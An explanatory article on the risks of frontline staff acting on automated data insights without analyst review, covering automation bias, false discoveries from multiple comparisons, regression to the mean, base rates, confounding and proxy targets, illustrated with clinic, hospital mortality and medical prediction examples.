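# Risks of acting on automated data analysis without specialist review

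## Acting on an automated analysis without an analyst

Organisations record nearly everything they do, including appointments, deliveries, sales, prescriptions and benefit claims. Managers used to ask a data analyst to query these records, judge what the data could support and write up an answer. Many software products now search the records automatically and send the results straight to the people who run the operation, often with a suggested course of action. An automated insight is a result of this kind, a pattern, alert, score or explanation that software draws from data and presents as a reason to act. The recipient is typically a frontline worker, which here means someone who carries out or directs daily operations and has no training as a data analyst, such as a nurse, caseworker, dispatcher or shop manager.

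The word "insight" has two meanings in this field. *Characterizing Automated Data Insights* (Law, Endert and Stasko, 2020), a review of 20 research tools, uses it for observations that automation reveals in data, as opposed to human interpretation. Other researchers reserve the word for what a person concludes after weighing a finding against knowledge of the subject. A frontline worker who mistakes an automated observation for this kind of conclusion may act on it before anyone has done that weighing.

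*Automated Insights*, a glossary entry from the analytics software vendor ThoughtSpot, describes a healthcare provider whose software flags an unusual rise in missed appointments at one clinic and finds that the rise coincides with recent parking construction. The operations team responds by starting a shuttle service. The entry does not name the provider or give any figures, so the example is not evidence. It is useful as an illustration because no analyst appears in it and nothing in it looks wrong.

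### The steps of an analysis

An analysis that ends in action has six steps: choosing the question, selecting the data, finding a pattern, ruling out other explanations, recommending an action, and taking it. Analysts go back and forth between these steps because they often find, after a first look at the data, that they need to change the question. Sending an automated analysis directly to staff changes who does each step.

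| Step | With an analyst | With direct delivery to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | The manager and the analyst agree on it | Whoever set up the software chose the measures it monitors |
| Select the data | The analyst picks the records and checks how staff entered them | The software reads the sources that someone connected to it |
| Find a pattern | The analyst runs queries and draws charts | The software scans many measures at many sites |
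| Rule out other explanations | The analyst tests rival explanations, and a colleague may check the work | Nobody, unless the organisation gives someone the task |
| Recommend | The analyst, with a note of the limits | The software, or the operations team after reading the explanation |
| Act | The operations team | The operations team |

The gap is in the fourth row. ThoughtSpot describes software of this kind as monitoring data, detecting patterns, examining contributing factors, writing a plain-language explanation and delivering it. Examining contributing factors resembles the analyst's fourth step, but it produces a candidate explanation, in this case the construction, while the analyst tries to disprove it.

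Research tools show a similar imbalance. Of the 20 that Law and colleagues reviewed, 12 mainly helped people explore data, four helped them communicate findings and three helped them answer a specific question. Only one was mainly for finding faults in the data. Commercial products have since moved further into cleaning and combining data. Urwin describes this change in *What Is Augmented Analytics?* (2025) but warns that the products may not take account of the industry the data come from.

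theory4ida's *Some risks and opportunities of automated data analysis* (2024), an essay by five researchers after a workshop at the Turing Institute, puts the change into simple notation. An analyst applies a series of operations f₁, f₂, … fₙ to data D, looks at the intermediate outputs y₁, y₂, … yₙ, and forms a conclusion K from them. At the fully automated extreme the software chooses the operations and interprets the outputs, and the person receives only K. The essay asks whether people need those intermediate outputs to call up what they already know. A table of missed appointments by day might remind a clinic manager that the reminder calls stopped in March. A sentence about parking probably would not.

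### What an analyst would ask first

A missed-appointment rate is a fraction, and an analyst would begin by looking at its numerator and denominator separately. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) does this for the mortality ratio of an English hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals). This ratio is the number of deaths divided by the number a statistical model predicts for patients of that kind, multiplied by 100. The trust's ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year, enough to mark it as a high-mortality hospital.

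Actual deaths were steady from month to month, but expected deaths had fallen. The patients did not appear to be healthier, but staff at the hospital with the sharper rise were recording fewer secondary diagnoses per admission, which made the patients appear less ill in the model. Mohammed and Stevens concluded that less complete recording explained part of the rise, though they could not say how much. They also describe eleven family doctors whose patients' death rates looked comparable to those of Harold Shipman, the English doctor who murdered patients. The number of their patients who died in nursing homes explained the excess.

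Mohammed and Stevens point to a procedure from Queensland, Australia, that starts with questions about the data and moves on to the quality of care only where the answers justify it. For the clinic, that order gives something like the following:

- Did more patients miss appointments, or did the clinic book fewer, so that the same number of absences became a larger share?
- Did staff change how they record late cancellations?
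- Is the rise larger than the clinic's usual week-to-week variation, given that a search across many sites will turn up some rises by chance?
- Did anything else change in the same weeks, such as the reminders, the mix of patients or the wait between booking and appointment?
- Did clinics with no construction nearby see the same rise?
- Did patients who arrive on foot or by bus miss as many appointments as those who drive?
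- If parking is the cause, would a shuttle help?

None of these requires advanced statistics, but several require data that the operations team may be unable to extract, and all require someone to think of asking.

Another option is to telephone the patients. *Personal Phone Calls Lead to Decreased Rates of Missed Appointments* reports the results when one practice for adolescents and young adults did this. Among 748 patients or parents, 39.2 per cent said they or their child had forgotten the appointment and 3.7 per cent named transport. The response rate was only 14.8 per cent, and a practice with a building site outside might well get different answers. Still, forgetting and clashes with work or family are common reasons elsewhere. *Which patients miss appointments with general practice and the reasons why*, a systematic review, found work or family commitments in seven of the 12 studies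 that discussed reasons, and forgetting in five.

The evidence on the last question in the list is mixed. *Effect of interventions for non-emergent medical transportation* (Shekelle, Begashaw and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven studies of help with transport and found lower odds of a missed appointment (odds ratio 0.63, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.48 to 0.83). The three controlled trials on their own gave an odds ratio of 0.71 (0.44 to 1.14), which is consistent with no effect. In one of the included studies, the share of appointments kept rose from 54 to 68 per cent among patients offered free rides and fell in a comparison group. In a controlled trial of 786 patients by the same team, the offer made no difference. A shuttle is therefore reasonable to try, but it might not work even if the diagnosis of the parking problem is correct.

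### Four forms of tool

The clinic example involves automatic findings in a dashboard. A dashboard is a screen of charts that tracks an organisation's main measures, and newer ones add written findings. Tableau, another analytics vendor, describes a product that detects drivers, trends, contributors and outliers for each measure and explains them in plain language. The product also sends the top-ranked findings to staff in email and Slack digests, according to a Tableau post of December 2023, so workers can read them without opening the dashboard. In the research tools that Law and colleagues reviewed, outliers were the most common type of finding. Seven tools reported associations between two numerical variables, all using a correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two things move together but does not show why.

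Risk scores rank people or cases by the likelihood of some outcome. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss COMPAS, which courts use to assess a defendant's future behaviour, and NarxCare, which guides physicians' prescribing. They also imagine a loan officer whose software labels an applicant high-risk because its data contain too few people with irregular earnings. Developers choose what a score predicts and which data it uses long before a worker sees the case.

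*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that a unit at Imperial College London has run for English hospitals since 2007. Each month the software compares deaths with expected deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures, and it produces an alert when the result crosses a threshold. The threshold allows a 0.1 per cent probability of a false alarm over the preceding 12 months. Unlike the clinic's software, this system has staff who review every alert before deciding whether to send it to the hospital.

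Language-model agents are the newest form. They use AI models that generate text and code to answer questions asked in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Put data to work* presents a "Data agent" for office staff that takes follow-up questions, lets users review the evidence behind a finding and builds dashboards in other vendors' products, including Tableau and ThoughtSpot. Here the worker again chooses the question, and the agent does most of the work of answering it. Being able to inspect the evidence is an improvement on getting only a sentence in an email, if the worker knows what to look for.

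### Approval and specialist review

In all four forms, a person usually makes the final decision, and an organisation may count that person's approval as a check on the software. When the clinic's operations manager approves the shuttle, she judges whether the budget will cover a van and whether the parking explanation sounds right. She may know something that isn't in the data, such as that the builders left the patients' car park open. But she has not seen the number of bookings or the figures from other clinics, and nobody has taught her to ask for them.

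Specialist review is a check of an analysis, before anyone acts on it, by someone trained in its method or subject. Who counts as a specialist depends on the claim. A pharmacist is a specialist for an alert about a drug interaction, but not for a staffing forecast. The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's guidance on the quality of analysis, separates this check from approval by dividing the work among four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose, an analyst carries it out, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checking was adequate. One person may hold several roles in quick or simple work, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. The assurer looks for errors and checks whether the analysis suits its intended use. For AI and other models whose workings are hard to see, the guidance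 puts greater weight on validation by subject experts.

On those terms the operations manager is a commissioner at most. She has accepted an analysis that no one assured.

Workers over-rely on automated advice when they follow it more than its accuracy warrants, and under-rely on it when they disregard it even though it is more accurate than their own judgement. An override is a worker's decision to act against the system's recommendation. Because an override may either correct a system's mistake or be a case of under-reliance, the number of overrides is a poor measure of how well people use a tool.

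Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it against other evidence. Researchers have documented it in aviation and medicine. It can lead a worker to do the wrong thing on the software's advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because no alert came (an error of omission). Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which the worker never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the worker looks at it and follows the software anyway. Both forms assume the worker could realistically have seen the evidence. Suppose the manager's own screen shows the same rise at clinics with no construction. She shows weak automation bias if she doesn't look, and strong automation bias if she looks and orders the shuttle anyway. If the figures are in a database she can't query, she has shown no automation bias, and training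 her to be more sceptical would not give her access to them.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite earlier research in which the bias tended to grow when a tool recommended a specific action instead of only supporting analysis. They also describe deference that has little to do with trust. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many doubted that tools such as COMPAS were reliable but preferred to use them anyway because doing so reduced their own professional risk.

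### The case for direct delivery

Vendors promote automated analysis mainly for its speed. ThoughtSpot describes the wait for a data team as a bottleneck, and OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* claims that the company's staff now get from question to insight in "minutes, not days". OpenAI is describing its own product, but the delay is believable. Its data platform holds 70,000 datasets, and finding the right table can take a data scientist hours, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*. While a clinic waits for an analyst, its appointments continue to go unfilled.

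Analysts are also scarce. The Government Analysis Function insists on independent checking but acknowledges that reviewers can be hard to find, and suggests sharing them between departments or reviewing only a sample of projects. A small clinic may have no analyst to ask, so without the automated insight its manager would realistically either guess or not notice the rise at all.

Analysts also make mistakes. The theory4ida essay notes that they may choose a model because it agrees with what they already believed, and that they routinely overlook other models that fit the data equally well. Software can run many analyses at once, including kinds that a given analyst has never learned.

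The best support for the claim that software finds what people miss comes from the mortality alerts. Cecil and colleagues, some of whom work at the unit that runs the alert system, say it was critical in detecting the failures of care at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust that later became the subject of a public inquiry. The system generated 860 alerts between 2007 and 2016, and Imperial sent 654 of them to hospitals. Cecil and colleagues examined 154 that the national regulator pursued. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69 per cent of those cases, and in 25 per cent they thought that failings might have affected patients' outcomes. They also found problems with the coding of records in half of the cases. The study has no comparison group, and a hospital that rereads a few dozen case notes may find something to improve even without an alert. Specialists had also already screened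 these alerts, so the results support automated searching more than delivery without review.

Review of this kind is slow. A median of 15 weeks passed between deaths crossing the threshold and the letter to the hospital, and investigations that included case notes took a median of 364 days. Few decisions in daily operations could wait that long. The Government Analysis Function advises matching the effort of checking to the harm an error could do, and not spending months on a simple analysis that has a minor influence on a decision. By that standard, the operations team could reasonably hire a van for a month and count the passengers, but acting as quickly to stop someone's benefits or medication would be much harder to defend.

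## Why automated searches find false patterns

The clinic manager received one finding, about parking, but did not learn how many comparisons the software had made before reporting it. A search that makes enough comparisons will find striking patterns where no real relationship exists. *VizRec* (2018), which presents a design for software that recommends charts, warns that a system left to explore without limit will eventually find an "interesting" chart even in random data. In *Towards Sustainable Insights*, Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues give an example from an online survey, in which people who go to saunas were more likely to know that Mike Stonebraker, a computer scientist, is not a character in *The Simpsons*. Nobody would act on that result, but a chance link between missed appointments and parking would be just as meaningless and much easier to believe.

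### Counting the comparisons

Software commonly reports a pattern if its p-value falls below a threshold, usually 0.05. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. A comparison with no real difference therefore has a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one such comparison passes rises with the number made, which statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. With four, it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent, as *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) calculates.

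The manager needs to know something different, which is how likely a pattern is to be false once the software has reported it. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, brought this question to wide attention in medicine. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the answer for business experiments:

expected share of false findings = π₀·α / (π₀·α + (1 − π₀)·power)

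Here π₀ is the proportion of comparisons with no real effect, α is the threshold, and power is the probability that the software reports an effect when there is one. The top of the fraction represents the false patterns that pass the threshold, and the bottom represents all the patterns that pass.

Suppose software monitors 10 measures for each of 5 patient groups at 40 clinics, which makes 2,000 comparisons. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the comparisons reflect a real effect, that power is 80 per cent and that the significance threshold is 0.05.

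| | Comparisons | Patterns reported |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 40 | 32 |
| No real effect | 1,960 | 98 |
| Total | 2,000 | 130 |

Of the 130 reported patterns, 98 (about 75 per cent) are false. Most of the list is wrong despite the 5 per cent threshold because there were 49 times as many opportunities for a false pattern as for a real one.

People can easily mistake the threshold for the error rate among the results it flags, and some vendors have done so. Kohavi and colleagues quote documentation in which Optimizely, a testing software company, told users who set a 90 per cent threshold to expect "a 10% error rate".

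The clinic measures in the example also tend to move together, so false patterns come in clusters, although their expected number stays the same. A manager might see missed appointments, late arrivals and complaints all rise at one clinic and treat them as three separate pieces of evidence, when one unusual week caused all three.

### How many of the patterns are real to begin with

The result depends heavily on the 2 per cent, which is an invented figure. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, does the same calculation for drug trials. He assumes that 10 per cent of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and finds that 36 per cent of the positive results are false. Loiselle and Ramchandra object in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* that scientists may choose hypotheses that are more likely to be correct.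 They point out that if at least 55 per cent of the hypotheses are correct, the share of false findings falls to the 5 per cent that people expect.

An automated search makes most of its comparisons without the kind of reason a scientist usually has for testing something. Zhao and colleagues note that tools which recommend charts or correlations test all or a large fraction of the possible combinations until something interesting appears. Ioannidis argues that findings become less reliable as researchers test more relationships and select them less carefully. He gives the extreme example of searching 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. If the study has 60 per cent power, a variant that barely crosses the 0.05 significance threshold has about a 0.12 per cent chance of being a real finding.

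Results from A/B tests at technology companies, which show two versions of a page to randomly chosen users and compare the results, suggest that even carefully chosen ideas often fail. Kohavi and colleagues collected published estimates of how often the new version is truly better, and calculated the share of apparent improvements that would be false at different levels of power. They used 0.025 for α because only improvements count as successes.

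| Organisation | Ideas that work | False at 80% power | False at 50% power | False at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% | 37% | 59% |
| Netflix, Booking.com, Google Ads | 10% | 22% | 31% | 53% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 22% | 41% |
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

The success rates are rough, and the companies may have counted differently. But staff had picked these ideas and thought them worth building. If only 8 to 33 per cent of such ideas work, 2 per cent does not seem especially pessimistic for an undirected search.

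### What a reader of the top findings cannot see

Few managers would read 130 findings, so the software usually ranks them and shows the first few. Among the tools in the review by Law and colleagues, one sorts some of its charts by p-value, while others sort by the strength of a correlation or the distance between two distributions.

Demiralp, Haas and colleagues (2017), in *Foresight*, describe a tool of this kind from IBM Research. It defines an insight as a strong instance of some statistical property, such as a high correlation, and displays the strongest instances first. The paper describes no check on whether chance could have produced them. In its demonstration, an analyst explores 25 indicators for 35 countries, which gives 300 possible pairs of indicators. If none of the indicators were related, about 15 pairs would still pass a significance threshold of 0.05, and the strongest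 correlation would typically be around 0.5. Many of the real indicators surely are related, such as long working hours and leisure time, the pair the analyst notices first. But she cannot tell from the ranking alone which correlations reflect real relationships.

Ranking patterns by p-value can help, however, because a pattern with a very low p-value is more likely to be real than one that barely passes. The 75 per cent in the clinic example is an average over all 130 patterns. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) accepted that false claims are more common than many suspect, but complained that Ioannidis's model made even strong evidence look weak. If the clinic software ranked its patterns this way and all the real effects were equally strong, about one of the top ten patterns would be false with 80 per cent power, compared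 with about eight with 20 per cent power.

The manager would see ten confidently worded sentences in either case. To tell which list she had, she would need to know how many comparisons the software made, the statistical power of each, and roughly how often similar searches find real patterns. An email digest that lists only the selected patterns omits this information. She couldn't work it out from the finding itself either, because "missed appointments rose 30 per cent at Clinic 14" reads the same whether someone asked about Clinic 14 in advance or the software picked it from 2,000 candidates.

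### Small sites at both ends of a ranking

Many tools rank sites by a measured rate, without any p-value. The sites at the top and bottom of such a ranking are often just the small ones, because their rates have larger standard errors. The standard error is how far an average typically falls from its true value by chance. It equals σ/√n, where σ is the spread of individual results and n is the number of results in the average. A site with 16 times as many appointments as another has a quarter of the standard error.

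If all 40 clinics had the same true missed-appointment rate of 20 per cent, σ for this yes-or-no outcome would be √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4. Twenty of the clinics have 25 appointments a week, so their standard error is 0.4/√25, or 8 percentage points. The other twenty have 400 appointments a week, so their standard error is 2 points. In a typical week, the large clinics' rates would range from about 16 to 24 per cent. Nearly half the small clinics would fall outside that range, and the most extreme would be near 5 and 35 per cent.

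A manager who visited the best-ranked clinics would find that they are small, and might conclude that patients are more loyal to small clinics. If she visited the worst-ranked clinics instead, which are also small, she might conclude that small clinics are badly organised. Neither conclusion would be justified, because the clinics in this example differ only in size.

### Why the largest effects shrink on a second look

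Choosing the highest of several results tends to exaggerate the effect, even when the effect is real, which researchers call the winner's curse. A measured result is the true value plus some luck, and the highest result has usually had good luck as well as a high true value. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) give a short proof in *Valuing Winners* for two options with true means μ₁ and μ₂ and estimates μ̂₁ and μ̂₂. Because the maximum is a convex function, the average of max(μ̂₁, μ̂₂) is at least as large as max(μ₁, μ₂). The winner's estimate is therefore too high on average, although each estimate on its own is correct on average.

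A significance threshold also inflates estimated effects, because results that overestimate the effect by chance are more likely to pass. Colquhoun simulated 100,000 experiments in which the true difference was 1, and averaged only those that passed the 0.05 threshold. The average was 1.14 when power was 0.78, about 1.4 when power was 0.46, and about 1.8 when power was 0.22. Smaller samples have lower power, so the observed difference has to be larger to pass.

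*Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the exaggeration may be. An earlier study of 919 visits had reported that changing web buttons from square to rounded raised the click rate by 55 per cent, from 7.19 to 11.18 per cent. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three commercial websites, with about two to three million users each. They measured increases of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 per cent, none of which was statistically significant.

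The size of the original sample explains much of this. The study's 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 3.7 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a much smaller difference could not have been statistically significant. On a click rate of 7.19 per cent, 3.7 points is an increase of about half, so the study could detect only a very large effect. If the true increase had been 2 per cent, according to Kohavi and colleagues, a significant result from a test of that size would have overstated it by a factor of about 28.

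The exaggeration matters most when an operations team has to weigh a benefit against a cost. A shuttle that seems to prevent 30 missed appointments a week may look worth the price of a van, but it may not be if it actually prevents only three.

Organisations can also encourage false findings without meaning to. In *Rewarding Noise*, Kessler (2026) models product teams that are rewarded for the measured effect of the changes they launch. These teams do best by running many imprecise tests, because each test is another chance to get a large result by luck, and the temptation grows as testing becomes cheaper. In 2024 one part of Amazon's business began to discount imprecise estimates. The number of tests fell by about 15 per cent and the typical standard error by over 30 per cent. The rules for launching changed at the same time, so Kessler cannot attribute the shift to the discounting alone.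 Still, a vendor's automated tools and a manager's targets could plausibly combine in the same way, because the tools make it easy to find impressive numbers and the targets reward people for reporting them.

### Why the worst sites improve without help

A site with an extreme result tends to move back towards the average when someone measures it again, because luck does not usually last. This is called regression to the mean. Berman and colleagues mention that, because of this effect, winners may perform worse after a decision-maker selects them. Clinics that software flags as the worst tend to improve for the same reason, which looks like success.

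Suppose the clinics' true rates differ, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points around the average of 20 per cent. One of the small clinics records 36 per cent, 16 points above average. The share of this excess that should persist is the variance of the true rates divided by the total variance, 4²/(4² + 8²), or one fifth. The clinic's expected rate next week is therefore about 23 per cent.

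If the manager starts a shuttle in between, she will see missed appointments fall by about 13 points even if nobody rides it. A poster in the waiting room would have looked equally effective. The software may detect the fall and report it as a new insight. Other managers might then copy the shuttle, and if they also try it at their worst clinics, they will probably see an improvement too.

Clinic size also matters. For a clinic with 400 appointments, the persistent share is 4²/(4² + 2²), or four fifths, so a high rate there probably reflects something that will still be true next week. Comparing clinics that got a shuttle with clinics that had equally bad weeks and didn't get one would show whether the shuttle helped. Managers rarely have this comparison, because they naturally respond to a list of the worst sites by doing something about all of them.

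### Alerts and base rates

The same arithmetic applies when software examines people instead of sites. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 patients for a condition that 100 of them have. The base rate, the share of patients who have the condition, is 1 per cent. The tool correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900.

A nurse using this tool receives 585 alerts, of which 90 are correct. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 15 per cent. The earlier formula also applies here, where π₀ is 99 per cent, α is the 5 per cent of healthy patients that the tool flags, and power is the 90 per cent of sick patients it detects. The expected share of false findings is 85 per cent.

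The tool's vendor could truthfully describe it as 95 per cent accurate, since it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 patients correctly. A tool that never raised an alert would be 99 per cent accurate on the same patients.

A tool's positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. Colquhoun uses figures close to those of a real screening test for mild cognitive impairment, which catches 80 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of people without the condition. In the whole population, where about 1 per cent have it, 14 per cent of positive results are correct. Among people over 60, where about 5 per cent have it, about 46 per cent would be correct. A tool that performed well in a specialist clinic may therefore produce a larger share of wrong positive results in general practice, where fewer patients have the condition.

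The alerts are still useful. An alert from the hypothetical tool raises a patient's probability of having the condition from 1 to 15 per cent, and only about one in 940 of the patients it does not flag has the condition. That is enough to justify another question or a cheap blood test, but it would be a poor reason to start a risky treatment. A nurse who knows only that the tool is 95 per cent accurate cannot tell which of these responses an alert justifies.

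### Whether more data solves the problem

Organisations that buy these tools often hold millions of records, and larger samples help guard against chance findings. They reduce the standard error and increase power, so real effects stand out better and selection exaggerates them less. Ioannidis counts small studies among the main reasons for false findings, and Zhao and colleagues accept that enough data makes chance differences less of a concern.

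However, 5 per cent of the comparisons with no real effect pass the threshold, whatever the size of the sample. If the clinics had so many records that power reached 100 per cent, the software would report all 40 real effects along with the same 98 false ones. The share of reported effects that are false would fall only from 75 to 71 per cent. To benefit more from the extra data, analysts would also have to tighten the threshold, as statistical corrections do.

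Zhao and colleagues point out that users of these tools often look at sub-populations, which may be small even in a very large dataset. If a million appointments a year are spread evenly over 40 clinics, 5 patient groups and 52 weeks, each clinic has about 96 appointments per patient group per week. A rate of 20 per cent measured on 96 appointments has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Large datasets also tend to record more about each case, and every extra measure adds to the number of comparisons.

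Some effects are too small to detect reliably even with a huge sample. When Kohavi and colleagues pooled their three button experiments, which had over seven million users in total, their best estimate was an increase of 0.21 per cent, but they could not rule out that the true effect was zero. The largest of the three sites had only a 39 per cent chance of detecting an increase of that size. A tiny difference found in a large dataset may be real but still too small to be worth acting on.

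More data also does not correct errors in how staff recorded it. Ioannidis counts such errors as bias in his model, where bias is the proportion of analyses that produce a finding only because of faults in design, data or reporting. *Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False* (2021) applies similar calculations to 444 statistical tests from research on computer security. It estimates that 94 of the 142 positive results were probably false, and finds that in heavily biased studies a larger sample makes almost no difference.

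Ioannidis (2007) notes in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* that bias limits the share of findings that are true, even as chance errors disappear. Suppose the clinics had unlimited data and a threshold strict enough to remove every chance result, but changes in how receptionists record cancellations created a difference in 5 per cent of the comparisons where patients' behaviour had not changed. The software would then report 40 real changes in behaviour and 98 differences caused by record-keeping.

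## Why a real pattern can recommend the wrong action

Even a pattern that is not due to chance can mislead the clinic manager. She can use it to predict what will probably happen if nothing changes, but to choose an action she needs to know what difference the action would make. For example, a reminder call may not help a patient who is very likely to miss his appointment because he can't get time off work, but it might remove most of the remaining risk for a patient who is already fairly reliable.

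### When helpful calls look harmful

Suppose the clinic's receptionists have time to phone half of the 1,000 patients with appointments this month. They mostly choose patients who have missed appointments before, whom the clinic classes as high-risk.

| Patients | Missed after a call | Missed without a call |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Low-risk | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
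| All | 125 of 500 (25%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

In both the high-risk and the low-risk group, patients who receive calls miss fewer appointments than patients who do not. But software that compares only the totals would correctly report that patients who receive calls miss 56 per cent more, which seems to be a good reason to stop calling.

The totals mislead because 80 per cent of the patients who got a call were high-risk, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A patient's risk influences both whether the receptionists call and whether the patient turns up. Risk is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences both things in a correlation and so makes one look like the cause of the other. In the extreme case, called Simpson's paradox, a pattern in the totals reverses within every group.

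An analyst would correct for this by applying each group's rate to the whole clinic, where half the patients are high-risk:

- if everyone gets a call: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% missed
- if nobody gets a call: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% missed

If the manager stopped the calls, missed appointments would rise from 205 a month to about 250. A larger sample would not have revealed this, because the totals for a million patients would still show 25 and 16 per cent, only more precisely.

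The correction assumes that, within each risk group, the receptionists' choice of whom to call is unrelated to who would have attended anyway. If they skip patients with no working phone number, and those patients miss more appointments, the calls will look more effective than they are. Phoning a random half of the patients would avoid the problem.

Splitting the data into groups can also create an error. Suppose the software separates patients who confirmed their appointment from those who did not. Calls work partly by prompting people to confirm, so a comparison among confirmed patients hides part of the benefit. The table could look the same whether the software split patients by risk or by confirmation. An analyst would split by risk but not by confirmation because she knows that the calls affect whether patients confirm, but not their past records.

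### Outcomes that earlier treatment has shaped

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. One of its programs produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors on the project also thought that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent patients with asthma home without the intensive care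 that had lowered their death rate.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose workings are hard to inspect. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers still decided against using the networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not tell what other misleading patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have been rated low-risk because doctors treated them aggressively.

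Caruana and colleagues later used the records of 14,199 patients to fit a model that people can inspect. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. They propose that experts review such a model and remove or reverse any dangerous terms.

In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) accept that the inspectable model exposed the problem but diagnose it differently. The original model estimated a patient's chance of surviving with usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know the chance of surviving at home. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two probabilities would be similar for patients with a low risk of dying in hospital, and this assumption failed for asthma patients. On this account, reversing the asthma term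 leaves the model estimating the wrong probability for everyone else. The criticism is convincing because an expert can only correct a term that looks odd. If treatment had made a dangerous condition look average instead of safe, probably nobody would have noticed. A nurse who received only the final score would not have seen the asthma term.

### Targets that stand in for something else

Developers can train a model only on recorded outcomes. If nobody has recorded the outcome they care about, they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product that predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost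 is convenient because many datasets include it and it needs no cleaning (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*).

Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Less money is spent on Black patients because access to care is unequal, so a low predicted cost did not mean that a patient was well. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients who receive extra help from 17.7 to 46.5. More accurate cost predictions would not have corrected it, because the costs themselves reflected the unequal access.

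Child protection agencies face a similar difficulty because they never learn of some maltreatment. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested a tool that predicts whether the agency will place a child in foster care. But the staff who used it also seem to have considered how much an investigation would help.

The clinic's missed-appointment rate is a proxy too. It matters because missed appointments waste staff time and leave patients without care. Removing unreliable patients from the clinic's list would lower the rate but leave more people without care.

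### Predictions that bring about what they foretell

A prediction can also change the outcome it describes. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how this can harm patients while the model continues to look accurate. In their hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, to ease their illness and not to cure it. Experts advise the centre to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The argument then runs as follows:

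1. Researchers use the centre's records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model correctly gives them a lower chance of survival.
2. The centre reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival, on the assumption that the side effects are worth it for them.
3. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The centre has therefore withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helps.
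4. More patients with fast-growing tumours now die within six months, as the model appeared to predict.
5. The centre checks whether the model still distinguishes survivors from other patients. It does so better than before, and the centre concludes that the model is working.

An invented example shows how the last step is possible. Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20 to 40 per cent in the first group and makes no difference in the second.

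| Who receives radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The AUC rises even though twenty more patients die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) show in a preprint of the same paper that when a model sorts patients into only two groups, the AUC is the average of two percentages. One is the share of survivors whom the model placed in the better group, which rises here from 60 to 75 per cent. The other is the share of all deaths that occurred in the worse group, which rises from 60 to 67 per cent.

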